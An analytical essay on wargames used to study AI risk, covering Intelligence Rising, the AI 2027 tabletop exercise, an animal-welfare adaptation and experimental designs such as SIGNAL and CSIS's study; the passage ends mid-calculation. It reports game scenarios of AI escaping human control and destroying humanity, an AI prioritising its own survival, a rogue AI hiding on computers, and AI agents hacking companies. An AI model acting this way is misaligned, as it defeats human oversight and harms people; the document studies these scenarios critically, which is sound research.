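Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Existing groups, most often of 8 to 12 people, arranged to play the other 38. These groups included four from AI companies, two from insurers, seven from think tanks or charities, and many made up of students and trainees. Nearly half of all 43 games were in the United Kingdom. At least 39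 included players who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

The evidence is the facilitators' recollection. They had filled in forms recording what happened for only 17 of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator the forms from that facilitator's games as a reminder. Each facilitator separately listed what he had learned about AI's likely effects, what kept recurring in play and how his views had changed. The three then sorted their answers into groups together. Writing the lists separately was sensible, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years and had all helped to design the game, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

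The most common pattern was a race. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety, then cut corners on it towards the end. Governments usually reacted to the last problem while companies were creating the next one, and global stability could fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes this weaker evidence about governments than it appears, although players could have acted early and mostly did not.

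Computing power became a source of conflict in most games. In around a third of the most recent ones, it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of the island's advanced chip factories. Cutting off chip supplies slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and made governments trust each other less. Teams that had fallen behind sometimes attacked the leader before it could deploy its most advanced AI. They feared that whoever deployed first could impose its values on everyone else.

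In these games China found it easier to nationalise its companies, while American governments more often formed partnerships in which the company kept the final decision about deployment. Facilitators also saw China take safety at least as seriously as the United States did. But most players were European or American and were less comfortable playing China, so this pattern may mainly reflect how they imagine a disciplined one-party state.

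At the end of almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players had argued for caution earlier in the game.

The game itself explains some of this. A team that waits gives its rivals another turn to win, and players know that gambling with humanity in a four-hour game has no real consequences. Still, some groups were more cautious earlier on and agreed to pause development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS. Those games often went better, although the facilitators thought such restraint might be less realistic. If anything here carries over to the real world, it may be that rivals find it easier to agree on a limit in advance than to hold back once one of them has a finished system. That would be worth testing in a game with different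 incentives, because 43 games under one set of rules cannot separate the players' judgement from the effects of the scoring.

### Faster than the designers expected

The designers of the structured game made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. A median estimate is the date by which a forecaster thinks something is as likely as not to have happened, so the designers thought the future shown in the game would probably take longer to arrive.

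Gruetzemacher and colleagues give two reasons. They wanted players to feel how fast progress might be and to conclude that it could be faster than they had expected, though at the time they did not intend to persuade anyone that the game's pace was accurate. They also wanted the geopolitics to stay fairly familiar throughout the game.

This second reason is close to RAND's case for freezing the baseline. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the compressed timeline among the game's limitations, explaining that they could not run a realistic role play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They wrote that rapid progress was "in no way certain" and stressed the game's bias towards it in every debrief. They also acknowledged that the faster pace made the game more dramatic. They thought decision-makers needed to prepare if AI might transform the world within decades, even if it might well take longer.

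AI progress then sped up, and the designers later judged, "to our chagrin", that the game's accelerated pace had been more accurate than their own forecasts. They also thought their 2020 technology tree was a surprisingly reasonable model of progress through 2024.

They did not publish a level-by-level comparison with real events, and a box labelled "Language 1" could mean many things. But there is other evidence that they were too cautious. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on every question about AI benchmarks and computing that came due in 2024 or 2025.

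This is a good argument for sometimes assuming faster progress than one expects. If the designers had built the game around their own forecasts, players in 2021 would have practised for slower progress than they were about to see. But this is only one case, and the designers did not choose the pace because they thought it was right. Someone who exaggerated the speed of another technology for the same reasons could easily have taught people to prepare for something that never came.

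The compressed timeline also affects how slow governments appear. A government gets two actions per two-year turn, however urgent things become, while the tree sets how far AI can advance in that time. If the designers speed up the AI without adding actions, governments will look slower. The finding that governments cannot keep up therefore depends partly on a ratio the designers chose. Running the same game with three actions per turn would be a simple way to find out how much.

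### What the tree missed

The designers got the speed roughly right, but they concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft while startups were producing much of the most innovative AI and many of the best products. New companies appeared in the game only as occasional shocks. The designers had included Microsoft mainly because of its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, so players could treat OpenAI as part of Microsoft but could not play it as a company with its own plans. Axios reported that by 2025 the teams could include OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

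Other gaps concerned how AI spread. The designers expected popular AI products but did not foresee ChatGPT, and its success surprised them. They had trouble modelling companies such as Meta and Mistral, which released models that anyone could download. In 2019 they had treated skilled researchers as the main scarce resource, because talent was then gathering at DeepMind. Computing power later became so important that they created separate rules for it, at a player's request.

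A technology tree shows players only the routes to advanced AI that its designers thought of. Players of the early versions sometimes got around the research rules by proposing new products or founding new organisations, which is one reason to keep the policy actions open-ended. Simplifying the tree to two lanes made the game easier to play but also tied it more closely to the designers' view of how AI would develop. The actors are easier to update than the routes, since an organiser can replace Tencent with DeepSeek in an afternoon.

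### Teaching, exploring or persuading?

A TIME journalist watched a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had put any resources into safety research that turn. One team eventually deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

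TIME objected that the game's designers believe powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will very likely be dangerous, and that this view is "baked into the game's rules". If they are wrong, its events will have little to do with reality. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the game, hoped that players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". He was not trying to model the future perfectly.

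This reply defends the game's usefulness but doesn't answer the objection. Conveying urgency is a good aim if the danger is real, but playing the game can't establish whether it is. The rules require safety work before AGI and punish everyone if there is too little, and the facilitator judges how safe the system is. A player who thinks advanced AI will be safe without much effort therefore can't fairly test that belief in the game.

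The designers have always had more than one purpose. CSER lists three: to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", to teach lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how players think about the problem. Making something feel plausible is persuasion, even if in a good cause. Gruetzemacher's plans for the game can also sound like advocacy. He told Axios he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination.

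It seems fairest to judge the game one question at a time. Intelligence Rising teaches players its designers' view that advanced AI is near and dangerous. It also lets them explore what rival governments and companies might do if that view is right, and their choices can surprise the people running the game. But those choices are not evidence that the view is right. Axios introduced the project as one that "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, which the game cannot do because a race is built into its rules.

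A technology tree also makes the assumption harder to see. In a Day After exercise, a sceptical player can point to the sentence in the briefing that seems implausible. In Intelligence Rising, the assumption is spread across dozens of cards, the odds on the dice and the facilitator's rulings, and players feel that they caused the outcome themselves. That feeling makes the method work so well as teaching, but it also means the game needs more disclosure than a briefing does. Telling players about the compressed timeline in the debrief helps, but by then they have spent an afternoon experiencing it. An organiser could show them the designers' actual forecasts before the first turn, though this would make the game somewhat less dramatic.

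Nobody outside the project can yet say how much the game changes what players believe. From talking to players during and just after games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that large changes were possible, that players became more comfortable discussing transformative AI, and that many became humbler about their own forecasts. They warn that these are only impressions. CSER describes surveys before and after play and promises publications "shortly". In February 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that a more rigorous study, based on surveys and interviews, was still under way. It seems not to have been published by December 2026. Because the project is evaluating its own game, an independent study would be useful even if this one is published.

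Even a good survey would have trouble measuring how the game changed players' minds, because the designers recruited mostly by word of mouth among people already interested in AI risk, who had less room to become more worried. The best-documented changes of mind are the facilitators'. After years of running the game, they were considerably more afraid that an AI race could lead to war. They were also more willing to accept China winning such a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They may have noticed consequences of their assumptions that they had not seen before, or they may have been persuaded by watching their own rules produce the same disasters 43 times.

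Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that others build narrower games about particular risks. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues describe one that Google DeepMind designed with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising. The game is about how AI may affect science and society, and players face the competing interests of policymakers, funders, academic researchers and company laboratories. According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*, it covers only the next five years. The short timespan leaves the designers less to invent, but Google DeepMind, as an AI company, has its own interest in what players come to believe about AI's effects.

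## Staying close to forecasts and present abilities

Some designers stay closer to the present than Google DeepMind did. They give players an AI much like those already in use, or one that a forecaster expects soon.

### Why some designers distrust large leaps

Players can reason about an AI only as far as they understand it. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player recalls a game whose participants included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. When the AI openly turned against people, the players had its servers unplugged around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone by hacking, by manipulating people or by "something we'd never even think of".

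The players may have been right, but they could not examine that last possibility, and no defence they proposed could have ruled it out. They had accepted that the AI was much cleverer than they were, and then concluded that they would lose to it. With a weaker AI, they could have asked which computers it could run on, how it would pay for them and who might notice.

A game's sponsors also have to take it seriously. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a report for people who run wargames, recommends making a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, without letting them drive the design or the analysis. If a minister finds the AI in a scenario absurd, they may ignore what the players learned about the ministry.

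A drawback of this advice is that the sponsors who most need a game about advanced AI may be those with the most outdated ideas about it. The report therefore also recommends that an independent board review the assumptions, and that sponsors play only on the red team and never adjudicate. Sponsors can also want a particular result. According to PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a video from the Hoover Institution, organisations have changed the rules of games to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. A sponsor who calls a scenario unrealistic may have a good reason, or may just dislike its implications.

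NATO's report on analytic wargaming says games should be realistic without copying the real world. They need validity, which is roughly the ability to support the conclusions people draw from them. PolicyEd borrows two kinds of validity from social science. A game has external validity if players act in it as they would in life, so they have to find it believable. It has internal validity if the scenario and rules do not push players towards a result the designer built in.

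By this standard, an imaginary AI does not make a game invalid. A treasury official might defend the treasury's budget in the game just as stubbornly as at work. But the stranger the AI is, the harder it is to tell whether players are behaving as they really would, because nobody has been in that situation.

Familiar technology does not guarantee accuracy either. For eight years, RAND researchers ran tabletop exercises involving Russia, mostly about defending the Baltic states, with armies and weapons that existed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they held discussions to compare how Russian forces had fared in the games with their relatively poor performance in the war. Although the games had been realistic, their designers still had to explain the differences. Designers of games about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) have no real event to compare their games with.

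### Crises that need no assumption

Officials can also rehearse many AI crises without imagining a new kind of AI. In June 2024 the US government held its first exercise on an AI attack, with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

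Two years later, AI agents were doing the hacking themselves. Deven Desai, who teaches law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists several cases in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026). OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face and some government sites. Anthropic's Claude hacked four companies' systems, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments.

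Desai objects to news reports that these agents "went rogue". Desai argues that people who do not specify what software is allowed to do should not be surprised when it tries everything that serves its goal. Talk of rogue agents also suggests that the companies could have done little to stop them. The same objection applies to some games, such as RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which nobody plays the AI companies. A scenario based on the Hugging Face case would include a developer, who could explain what the agents had been told to do but might be reluctant to.

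In a more alarming case, during the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and American planes took off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false. According to Hayes's (2026) summary in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, an analyst had accepted an AI tool's conclusion and then used AI to turn it into a credible-looking report.

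Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, that this incident shows the technology industry is too busy imagining doomsdays to pay attention to a real one. Biddle complains that people who expect AI to end humanity are vague about how it would do so. In this incident, by contrast, a language model under direct human supervision nearly misled the United States into a war with another nuclear power.

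*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept two weeks before Biddle's article, took a similar view. It argued that accepting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means ignoring data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender used the ship incident to make a similar case in The Guardian. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they argued that policymakers pay too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence and too little to unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Slashdot adds that nobody had yet independently verified the incident, which CNN attributed to unnamed sources.

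If the account is accurate, the incident would make an excellent realistic game. Officials could receive the report without learning how the analyst had produced it, and have an hour to decide what to do about the ship. The organiser would watch whether anyone asked where the claim came from. The game would not need to assume AI abilities beyond today's, and a military headquarters could learn from it exactly which check was missing.

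Biddle's claim that imagined disasters are a distraction is harder to establish. Heavy press coverage of rogue AI and one close call do not show that the coverage led anyone to neglect military AI. Biddle also relies on an imagined disaster. The article says that the incident could have led to human extinction, but the false report would first have had to cause a clash at sea, then a war, then a nuclear exchange that killed everyone. That chain of events is worth thinking through, as scenario writers do.

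Nobody seems to have replied to Biddle directly. But Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, written in July 2026, two months before Biddle's article, suggests an answer. Hugging Face did not know who had broken into its systems until OpenAI disclosed that its own model was responsible. Nonzero argues that a government could mistake an attack like this for one by another state, and that this could lead to a world war.

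RAND's players had faced almost the same problem the year before in Robot Insurgency, where their whole response depended on whom they blamed. Their scenario was much more extreme than the Hugging Face break-in, but their main request was for a fast way to trace such attacks, and a government that had acted on it would have been better prepared for the break-in. It might not have been any better prepared for the false report about the ship. Officials have limited time for exercises, and Biddle's argument is a good reason to spend some of it on AI tools already in use.

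### What the AI companies rehearse

AI companies are running their own exercises, partly about what would happen to the companies themselves. Top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have privately been working through how the public and politicians might revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to the October Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

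In October, a month before the midterm elections, the planners assumed that Democrats would emerge stronger and try to shut AI down quickly, but would find it difficult. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download many capable models. The planning includes red-teaming worst cases, but Curi reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at that point and wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after the first disaster.

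An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". That is sensible, since a company can prepare for a blackout without expecting one. But Curi reports that many top AI researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable. Their view deserves some weight, since they know more than outsiders about unreleased models. It is hard to check as a forecast, though, because they have not defined "major".

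If these exercises start with the public revolt, they start rather late. RAND's nuclear exercises took players back to "the day before" to ask what could have prevented the crisis. An AI company has more to gain from this step than a government, because the company makes many of the decisions that come before an AI accident.

### Starting from AI 2027

A designer who wants to go beyond today's AI without inventing everything can take the AI's abilities from a published forecast. The forecaster has already decided what the AI can do and when, and has usually explained why.

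The best-known game of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI increasingly takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people that begins partway through this scenario. The group has run it more than 30 times, and players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

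Play starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that is better than any human at writing software. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

The designers chose this moment because it is the last in their scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates the work of a research engineer. They also doubt that any of these companies will soon be secure enough to keep China out, and they see the race getting closer. After April 2027, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and the players take over at that point.

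In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes one run in which he played the AI. About a dozen people sat around a table, playing roles that included the American president and the White House chief of staff, and one person represented the entire AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A member of the forecasting team facilitated the game.

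Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The roll went badly for humanity, and the AI would put its own survival ahead of doing right by people if the two conflicted. The dice reflect the designers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably behave as intended. They also give players who are less worried about AI some chance of seeing the AI turn out well, although the designers still choose the odds.

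The problem of understanding returns as the AI improves, because within a few rounds a person has to make plans for an AI that is supposed to be cleverer than anyone in the room. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," Adler points out, adding that a real one could probably come up with better plans. The person playing the AI can learn from the forecast that it has become superhuman, but not what a superhuman AI would do.

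Most runs end with superintelligence. In some, governments react so little that the leading company ends up with the power. The AI does what people intended in some runs but not in others. According to the AI Futures Project, cyberattacks happen in every run, Taiwan is invaded in some, and a few escalate to a third world war. This variety suggests that the players' choices and the dice affect the ending. We learn less from the arrival of superintelligence, because the forecast already included it.

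Four hours may also be longer than players need. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played both this exercise and a similar 90-minute game thought they had perhaps learned about as much from the shorter one. This is one player's impression, but organisers could easily test it.

### The same game, with animals

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise to test animal advocates' strategies. Its organisers first ran the original game to learn how it worked. They then wrote an animal welfare scenario, ran it once, and revised it for 19 leaders of the animal movement who met in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the revised game, which lasted three hours and had four rounds. Players worked in pairs as governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, makers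 of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media.

The story opens in January 2029, with J. D. Vance as US president. China is introducing Golden Wing, an AI-enabled system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American laboratories had developed AGI.

Advocates campaigned against Golden Wing in several parts of Africa, but had little effect on people who wanted cheap chicken. The American government banned cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, in the first round. At one AI company, vegan employees went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until AGI arrived, when the employees became replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them.

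The failed strike is a good example of what an exploratory game can find. Advocates who rely on sympathetic employees inside AI companies will lose that source of influence if the companies no longer need the employees. The point is obvious in hindsight, and it holds whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2049.

Both versions of the animal game ended with the United States and China escalating towards war and animal welfare pushed aside. This shared ending, which one player called striking, is weak evidence that events would really go this way, because the same organisation wrote both versions and based them on a game about a race between the two countries. Sentient Futures would now make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race, which suggests that the race had dominated play.

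The organisers state clearly that the game is not a prediction, but some of its lessons resemble predictions. One player left more convinced that the movement's opportunity to influence the future was closing rapidly. The organisers also note that some events that seemed outrageous in play resembled real ones. A donor in the game tried to assassinate the president, and the day after the game someone assassinated the activist Charlie Kirk. A story with this many dramatic events will sometimes resemble the news by chance, and such a resemblance doesn't show whether the AI in the game is plausible.

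### Does a forecast make the leap smaller?

Basing a wargame on a published forecast lets players read the reasoning before they arrive and say which step they reject. Because the forecast has dates, everyone can eventually see how far wrong it was. The AI Futures Project also invites correction to a degree that few scenario writers do, offering $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work and at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast.

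A forecast may give players a better reason to accept an AI that outperforms every programmer, but they still have to imagine an AI just as unlike the ones they have used. In the *AI 2027* exercise, play begins at the point where the forecasters become much less confident, so the forecast gives good support for the game's starting point but little for the world war at the end.

Some of the support is also circular. The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen earlier tabletop exercises, with hundreds of people, when it wrote *AI 2027*, and the present exercise starts from that scenario. If the early players expected a desperate race with China, their expectation may have shaped the scenario, and later players may then have received it as part of a forecast.

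Other designers now use the same scenario. Contrary Research has a game inspired by *AI 2027* in which five teams submit their decisions to an AI game master, with no dice. If several of these games produce the same crisis, the results are not independent findings, because the games share a starting point.

Forecasts also change while people are still playing the games based on them. AI Futures Project (2025) updated its forecasting model in December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027* appeared. Adaptations can move even further from the original forecast. Sentient Futures, for example, kept the structure of the exercise but wrote a new scenario, which it describes as an amateur forecast. Someone who hears only that the game comes from *AI 2027* could easily trust details such as its chickens and its 2029 date more than the organisers do.

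A forecast narrows the leap a little at the start, mainly by stopping designers from choosing whatever abilities would make the best story. After that, it mostly makes the leap look better founded. To limit the damage, a facilitator could tell players where the forecast ends, as the AI Futures Project already does on its website. Forecasters can also be too cautious, as the designers of Intelligence Rising were when AI progress outran their estimates.

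### Imaginary equipment for the Army of 2025

The US Army had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it wanted to plan for wars decades away. In February 1996 it set up the Army After Next project to look about thirty years ahead. According to *The Annual Report on The Army After Next (AAN) Project, July 1997* (U.S. Army, 1997), planners imagined themselves in 2025 and looked back to find a clearer course towards it. This is close to the backcasting RAND used in its nuclear exercises, but over a much longer period.

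RAND researchers Ben-Horin and Schwarz proposed two separate efforts in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, their review of an earlier Army concept. One would start from current doctrine and vary it over the next 10 to 15 years to estimate what the Army would need. The other would look 30 to 40 years ahead, where projections are highly speculative, and compare several visions to stimulate thinking. The time spans would have to be much shorter for AI, but separating the two efforts still makes sense. A ministry could use a game based on present AI to write its emergency plans, and a more speculative one to find what those plans missed.

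Army After Next looked further ahead, and its players had to work with equipment that did not exist. *Issues and Insights from the Army Technology Seminar Game* (Darilek, Pirnie and colleagues, 2001) describes a spring 1998 game that brought military officers together with civilian scientists and technologists. The organisers took 15 short scenarios from earlier games and decided in advance on each mission and the capabilities the force would need. They then gave players "System Cards", each listing the specifications of an imagined system and the technologies that engineers could use to build it. Players revised the cards, added new ones and compared them to identify the most important technologies.

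The cards gave players something definite to argue about. If a card described a vehicle that depended on a much lighter power source, a scientist could question the power source while an officer asked whether the vehicle would be useful. Players could also change a card they found unconvincing, which they cannot do in a Day After exercise or in a game that follows a fixed forecast.

Even so, Darilek and colleagues gave the scenarios a lukewarm review for RAND. They thought the scenarios could reveal many useful issues about technology, but that the Army was not getting the most value from them. The organisers needed to link the abilities the force required more clearly to particular systems, and those systems to technologies. They also needed to decide what kinds of discussion would produce the information they wanted. These are design faults, which could be fixed while keeping the equipment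 just as imaginary.

The Army's games were also useful for questions that did not depend on a particular invention. RAND's *Protecting the Homeland* (2002) drew on them to study how an enemy might attack targets inside the United States during a war.

RAND also supported the Army's games with detailed computer simulations of combat, which Herbert, Steeb and colleagues (1999) used to assess the new concepts and technologies. An analyst could test an imagined vehicle in a simulated battle because the physics of armour and the range of a gun were well understood. Nobody has a comparable simulation for an AI that plans better than the game's designers.

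## Varying the AI's abilities as an experiment

A designer can measure how assuming the imagined AI exists affects the players, even without a simulation of it. Some groups play with the assumption, others play the same game without it, and the designer compares their decisions.

The AI games described so far did not do this. Everyone who played RAND's Robot Insurgency faced runaway AI agents, so nobody can tell which of the players' requests were specific to that threat and which they would have made after any large cyberattack. If half the groups had learned in the second turn that foreign hackers were responsible, RAND could have compared their requests with those of the other groups.

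Designers learn the most from a capability assumption when they use it as a treatment, the only thing that differs between two sets of groups. This is a strict form of Bartels's "alternative conditions" games. Players don't have to find the assumption likely, and the designer doesn't have to defend it as a forecast, because the experiment tests only what difference it makes. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a forum post proposing games about AGI, points to military games that already work this way, in which one group fights with current capabilities and another with new ones.

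### Control, random assignment and repetition

A designer might want to know whether officials are more likely to recommend that the government take control of the company if its AI has done all its researchers' work since 1 March. Half the groups read a briefing with that premise. The other half, the control groups, read a briefing of the same length in which the AI helps the researchers about as much as AI does today.

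To control the experiment, the designer keeps everything else the same, including the roles, the time allowed and the news in the second turn. The two briefings should also be as equally alarming as possible, or the designer may measure only the effect of a more frightening briefing.

Random assignment means letting chance decide which groups get which briefing. If officials in Washington got the premise and students in London got the ordinary version, any difference in results might come from the players. With enough groups, chance spreads differences between players roughly evenly across the briefings, including differences nobody thought of.

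Groups disagree even when they read the same page, and one forceful player can change the outcome of a whole run. It therefore takes many runs to tell whether the gap between the two versions is larger than the usual variation among groups.

Researchers call this experimental wargaming. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* that the aim is to detect a change in behaviour, not to predict behaviour. They argue that the comparison can be sound even if players don't act as they would in life, because both sets of groups play the same game. If everyone is bolder than usual, for example, the boldness affects both sets. But players might be especially reckless with an imaginary superintelligence, and then the difference between the sets would itself be unrealistic, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the result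 to a real government.

### Two nuclear experiments

SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear weapons and strategic stability, had enough players for a proper comparison between two versions of the game. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used it to study whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Three players run imaginary countries, two of them nuclear-armed, and compete for territory, resources and infrastructure over five rounds. Fixed rules decide what happens, so the game needs no umpire. The nuclear powers have only large nuclear weapons in the control version, while the treatment version adds small, precise ones and others designed to disable electronics.

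The data cover 425 games with 1,275 players, many of them recruited online or through a university laboratory. There were 209 games of the control version and 216 of the treatment version. The smaller weapons made no statistically significant difference to nuclear use. The regression figures imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. Even with this many games, the true effect of the smaller weapons could be anywhere from lowering that share by about 8 percentage points to raising it by about 9.

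Reddie and Goldblum also put similar choices to 208 people in a survey. There, the smaller weapons raised the share recommending nuclear use from about 33% to about 64%, again going by the regression figures. The game may not have shown such a large effect because players were more careful when a live rival could retaliate, or because nuclear use was already so common that new weapons could add little. In their essay on the art and science of wargaming, Goldblum and Reddie report "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. That support comes mainly from the survey.

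The gap between the survey and SIGNAL matters for AI games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider decision games especially useful for collecting data, but these short question-and-answer exercises are more like the survey than like SIGNAL. An assumption about AI might therefore have a much larger effect in a decision game than in a game like SIGNAL.

In the International Crisis Wargame, teams talked face to face or online. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players in 115 teams, who played in places including the US Naval War College, Thailand and Norway. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command network, a weakness that let the neighbour disable the team's own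 network, both, or neither.

The designers made the cyber weapon more effective than any they thought likely to exist. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how states behave. If even an extreme weapon made no difference, the designers could conclude that a realistic one would not either. The same reasoning supports giving players an exaggerated AI, but it applies only if the AI makes no difference. If the AI does change decisions, someone has to rerun the game with milder versions to find out where the change begins.

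The cyber weapon changed teams' decisions. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, more violent one, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used them, as did 11% of those with both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability. No other team did. These percentages represent only about ten teams, so the exact figures mean little. Vulnerability mostly made teams cautious, while confidence in the cyber weapon made them bolder. This was unexpected, because many scholars had argued that a vulnerable state would strike first out of fear. However, some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders or automatic systems the power to launch, which would make an accidental war more likely.

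In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote a cyber attack on the neighbour's network into their plans, even though their briefing told them they had no access to it. Players in the control groups of an AI game could just as easily bring in the superintelligence they have read about. The facilitator would have to stop them, or at least record it, because otherwise the two versions of the game would become more alike and the comparison would understate the effect of the AI's abilities.

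### What CSIS tested

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, applied the method to AI and deterrence. In early 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

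The organisers divided the players at random into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same information about the crisis, the military balance and Green's goals. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it in making decisions. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent each round.

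In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. CSIS had rated each response from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers and others. Players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's military network it should hit: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. In the third round, Purple struck much more widely, including at Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and players chose again. They also rated how likely their responses were to lead to nuclear escalation.

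CSIS found no statistically significant difference on most of these measures, including how forceful the groups' first responses were, what they wanted to hit and how they judged the nuclear risk. Both groups usually combined several kinds of pressure. However, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, against four in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice faint signals. Players who did not know chose mid-range responses more often (60% of their choices, against 36%) to test what Purple could do.

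The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI responded more aggressively, though without using nuclear weapons. They described this as "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a strong conventional response would make up for what they did not know. CSIS concludes that finding out how a rival uses AI should be a priority for intelligence agencies in a crisis.

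That is a reasonable idea to test further, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The players in each room also talked to one another, so the 29 people's answers were not independent.

CSIS's broader claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes well beyond what the experiment tested. Both groups faced a rival, Purple, that had AI, and the groups differed only in what they knew about it. To test the effect of the AI itself, CSIS would have needed a version in which Purple had none, or much less, which it suggests for future work.

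*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) varied what an AI could do. It put 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise the American president in a fictional 2026 crisis near Taiwan. Teams were told at random that a new AI weapon was either more or less accurate and that its crew was either well or poorly trained. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on their decisions. The president then used the weapon whatever the team had advised, it misfired, and Chinese militia were among the casualties. The teams' response depended on whether China wanted to escalate. This suggests that players cared more about the opponent than about the weapon's accuracy, but it is weak evidence about how they would treat an AI that could replace a company's researchers. A more extreme treatment, like the one in the International Crisis Wargame, would have made the lack of an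 effect more informative.

### What forty runs would cost

Suppose that 20% of the control groups would recommend taking over the AI company, and that the premise raises this to 60%. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise this large, known as 80% power. The designer also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. A standard approximation gives the number of groups needed for each version:

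(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2)² ≈ 19.6

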